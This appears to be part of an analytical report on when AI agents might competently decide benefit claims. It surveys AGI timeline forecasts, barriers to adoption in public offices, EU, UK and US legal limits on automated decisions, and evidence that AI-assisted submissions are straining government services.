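No well-known forecast is about when AI will handle benefit claims. Most are about artificial general intelligence (AGI) or the automation of AI research, and their definitions differ.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. In the scenario, as Naam describes it, by late 2026 agents complete software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 they complete tasks that take more than a year. GPT-6 Astra's reported work week falls well short of that. The group has since revised its forecasts. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, puts the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months.

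Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though a target is weaker evidence than a forecast. OpenAI says it has met a similar earlier goal, which was to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has two relevant questions. The first is when a "weakly general" AI system will exist, meaning one that can pass a version of the Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the math part of an American college entrance exam, and learn an old video game. The second is when a system will be able to pass a harder Turing test, give expert-level answers across many subjects, program well, and assemble a model car from its instructions. In July 2026, the forecasts were August 2028 for the first and October 2032 for the second.

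The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts a much more demanding question about AGI, which it defines as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the median forecast is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions.

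| Forecast | Date | Would it imply competent case handling? |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: software tasks of more than a year | End of 2027 | No, because it covers only software |
| OpenAI: an automated AI researcher | March 2028 | No, though such a system could speed up progress on everything else |
| Metaculus: weakly general AI | August 2028 | No, a system could pass without ever running a case |
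| Metaculus: general AI | October 2032 | Probably for most of the reasoning, but no part of the test lasts for weeks |
| Forecasting Research Institute: AGI | 2050, if before 2100 | Yes, with a great deal to spare |

Only the last, the institute's definition, would clearly be enough, and it requires far more than an office needs. An office needs a system that can do one job as well as a capable newcomer. The definition requires a system that beats nine out of ten professionals in every such job, including surgeons' paperwork and judges' opinions as well as benefit claims. AI systems could be deciding most claims competently for many years before they met it. The forecast of 2050 is therefore a poor guide to when casework might change, even if it is right.

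Some forecasters expect the METR trend to slow. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that it will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of developers' spending on computing. A company can easily multiply a small budget by ten, but once that budget is a large part of the total, it can grow only about as fast as the total. The post still gives a median estimate of three years until AGI.

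Recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it, at least in software. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that within weeks, her January predictions about software engineering in 2026 already seemed much too conservative. The Forecasting Research Institute also thinks its own median expert is underestimating progress. But the evidence in both cases comes mostly from benchmarks, while the slow growth Naam found was in real work.

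A range from 2027 to the early 2030s seems reasonable for an agent that could decide most disputed claims as well as a sharp generalist. The early date is plausible if METR's trend applies to casework with little delay and high reliability improves as fast as the 50% horizon. The later date is plausible if there is a hundredfold gap in level, slower growth, or both. For claims from undisputed layoffs, ability is probably no longer the main obstacle.

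### From a capable system to one in use

An office may take years to adopt a system that can already do the work. Bullock and colleagues list causes of delay, including old software that is hard to connect to new systems, a shortage of people who can install and run AI systems, employers' restrictions on using them, and a lack of training. Public trust can also be slow to develop.

Old software becomes less of an obstacle as agents get better at using screens, but it still limits how much an agent can do safely. If the software supports it, an office can give an agent its own account, restrict what that account may change, and record everything it does. If the software has one shared login and no way to undo a closed claim, a careful office will probably keep the agent out, however well it scores on benchmarks.

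Unpublished procedures are a bigger obstacle for outside advisers than for the office itself. A chatbot can't read Missouri's policy memos, which are behind a password, but the state could give them to its own agent in an afternoon. Unwritten habits are harder to pass on. If staff know that one employer's payroll department only answers the phone on Tuesdays, somebody has to tell the agent, and staff who fear for their jobs may be reluctant to.

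Buying the system takes time as well. Suppose an office needs 18 months to write a specification, invite bids, test the winner and install it, and the contract fixes the model at the start. If the horizon doubles every four months, the best model available when the system is switched on would have a horizon about 22 times as long as that of the model in the contract. A contract that lets the supplier replace the model would avoid this, but the office would then have to test each replacement.

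### Legal limits on automated decisions

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right applies only to individuals, so it wouldn't cover a firm's permit. Article 22 also allows national law to authorise automated decisions, as long as that law provides safeguards.

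Germany has used this leeway cautiously. Its general law on administrative procedure permits a fully automated decision only if another legal provision allows it and the decision involves no discretion or margin of judgement. A separate rule for social benefits permits automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. A claim based on an undisputed layoff could qualify under either rule, but the care worker's claim probably couldn't.

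A decision can fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a person gives the final approval. In the SCHUFA case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on the score. The same reasoning could apply when an official approves whatever an AI agent recommends.

The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight, risk management and records of operation for systems that public authorities use to decide eligibility for essential benefits, which it classes as high-risk. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

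British law is more permissive. The Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions if an official is responsible for operating it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the UK's version of Article 22, so an office may now let a machine alone make many significant decisions, provided that people are told, can object, and can have a human intervene. Stricter conditions still apply to sensitive data such as health records, which most disability claims contain. The Department for Work and Pensions says that its staff will always decide, but this is a policy, which a later government could change more easily than a law.

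The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, so the limits come from the constitutional guarantee of due process and the rules of each programme. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before a state stops someone's welfare payments. Federal law requires SNAP offices to certify applicants through public employees hired under merit rules, so an agent probably could not award food assistance by itself. Unemployment insurance seems to allow more automation, since Kansas already automates decisions on some claims. States also have a financial reason for caution. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that people whom the MiDAS program had wrongly accused could sue the state for damages.

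None of these laws stops an agent from reading the file, drafting the questions, tracking down the payroll records and preparing a decision for an official. But they could still require an official to make the decision long after the agent has become the better judge, which would keep coverage low.

### AI-assisted claims

People who write to offices can use AI now, while the offices wait to adopt it. In *Flood warning*, an opinion piece in Computer Weekly, the consultant Tom Loosemore describes asking an AI agent whether his council tax band was fair. The agent told him that his band was higher than all his neighbours' and suggested next steps. He stopped it there, but believes it would have gathered evidence from public records, written an appeal and sent it, for about 12p.

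Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for signs that this is already happening. They used language models to search public information on services in 12 countries and found 2,288 candidates. They kept a service only if AI could plausibly make it easier to use, demand had changed in a way consistent with AI use, and an official or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI. A person checked each case. This left 84 cases in 11 countries, and in 58 of them government officials had attributed the change to AI.

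The surges were more often in the length and complexity of requests than in their number. Schmitz and colleagues classed 76 of the 84 cases as more complex requests, 50 as a higher number of requests, and 42 as both. In 87 percent of cases, the cause was easily produced, legally sophisticated text. Some German social courts largely attributed a 55 percent rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims, and some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. In Brazil, people sent AI-generated medical certificates to get disability benefits. Hardly any cases involved agents that navigate a government website by themselves.

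The study can't show how much of any surge AI caused. Demand for benefits also depends on the economy and policy changes, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT came out in 2022. Officials may also find AI a convenient explanation for a backlog. But the researchers probably missed many cases, because AI-written answers in a short online form look like any others. The 84 cases are good evidence that AI-assisted submissions are putting pressure on some offices, but they don't measure how common the problem is.

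These submissions change which cases an office has to decide, as well as how many. Take the 1,000 invented claims again, with 700 undisputed layoffs at ten minutes each and 300 disputed quits at an hour each. Many layoffs are undisputed only because replying is too much trouble for the employer. If employers' agents start contesting 200 of them, and each then takes an hour:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
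| Undisputed layoffs | 700 | 500 |
| Disputed claims | 300 | 500 |
| Total work | 417 hours | 583 hours |
| Work left if a system decides every undisputed layoff | 300 hours | 500 hours |

The system is as accurate as before, but its coverage has dropped from 70 to 50 percent, and staff have two-thirds more work. An office that bought it to cut its backlog might conclude that the system had failed.

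Agents would also change what claimants write. With an agent's help, the care worker would put the staffing in her first sentence, with dates and copies of her complaints. That would make the decision fairer and quicker, and remove one of the hardest parts of reading the file. But a worker who quit because she disliked nights could also use an agent, and its leading questions might shape her account to fit the case law. Once every claim describes unsafe staffing and prompt complaints, the office can learn little from how a claimant tells her story. It would have to do more checking with people who have no reason to help her, such as a payroll company or a former colleague. It would also have to reset any confidence threshold based on claims written without agents.

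Governments had responded in 56 percent of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. In 21 cases they introduced their own AI tools, nearly all of which handled only one step. In 14 they made applying harder, as when Japanese authorities blocked comments from certain internet addresses. Schmitz and colleagues expect such barriers to work and to be the fastest response, since redesigning a service or deploying agents to process claims takes preparation. The barriers also fall hardest on people who already find applying difficult. If the office required every claimant to attend a 9 a.m. appointment, it would receive fewer machine-written claims, but also fewer claims from people who work nights.
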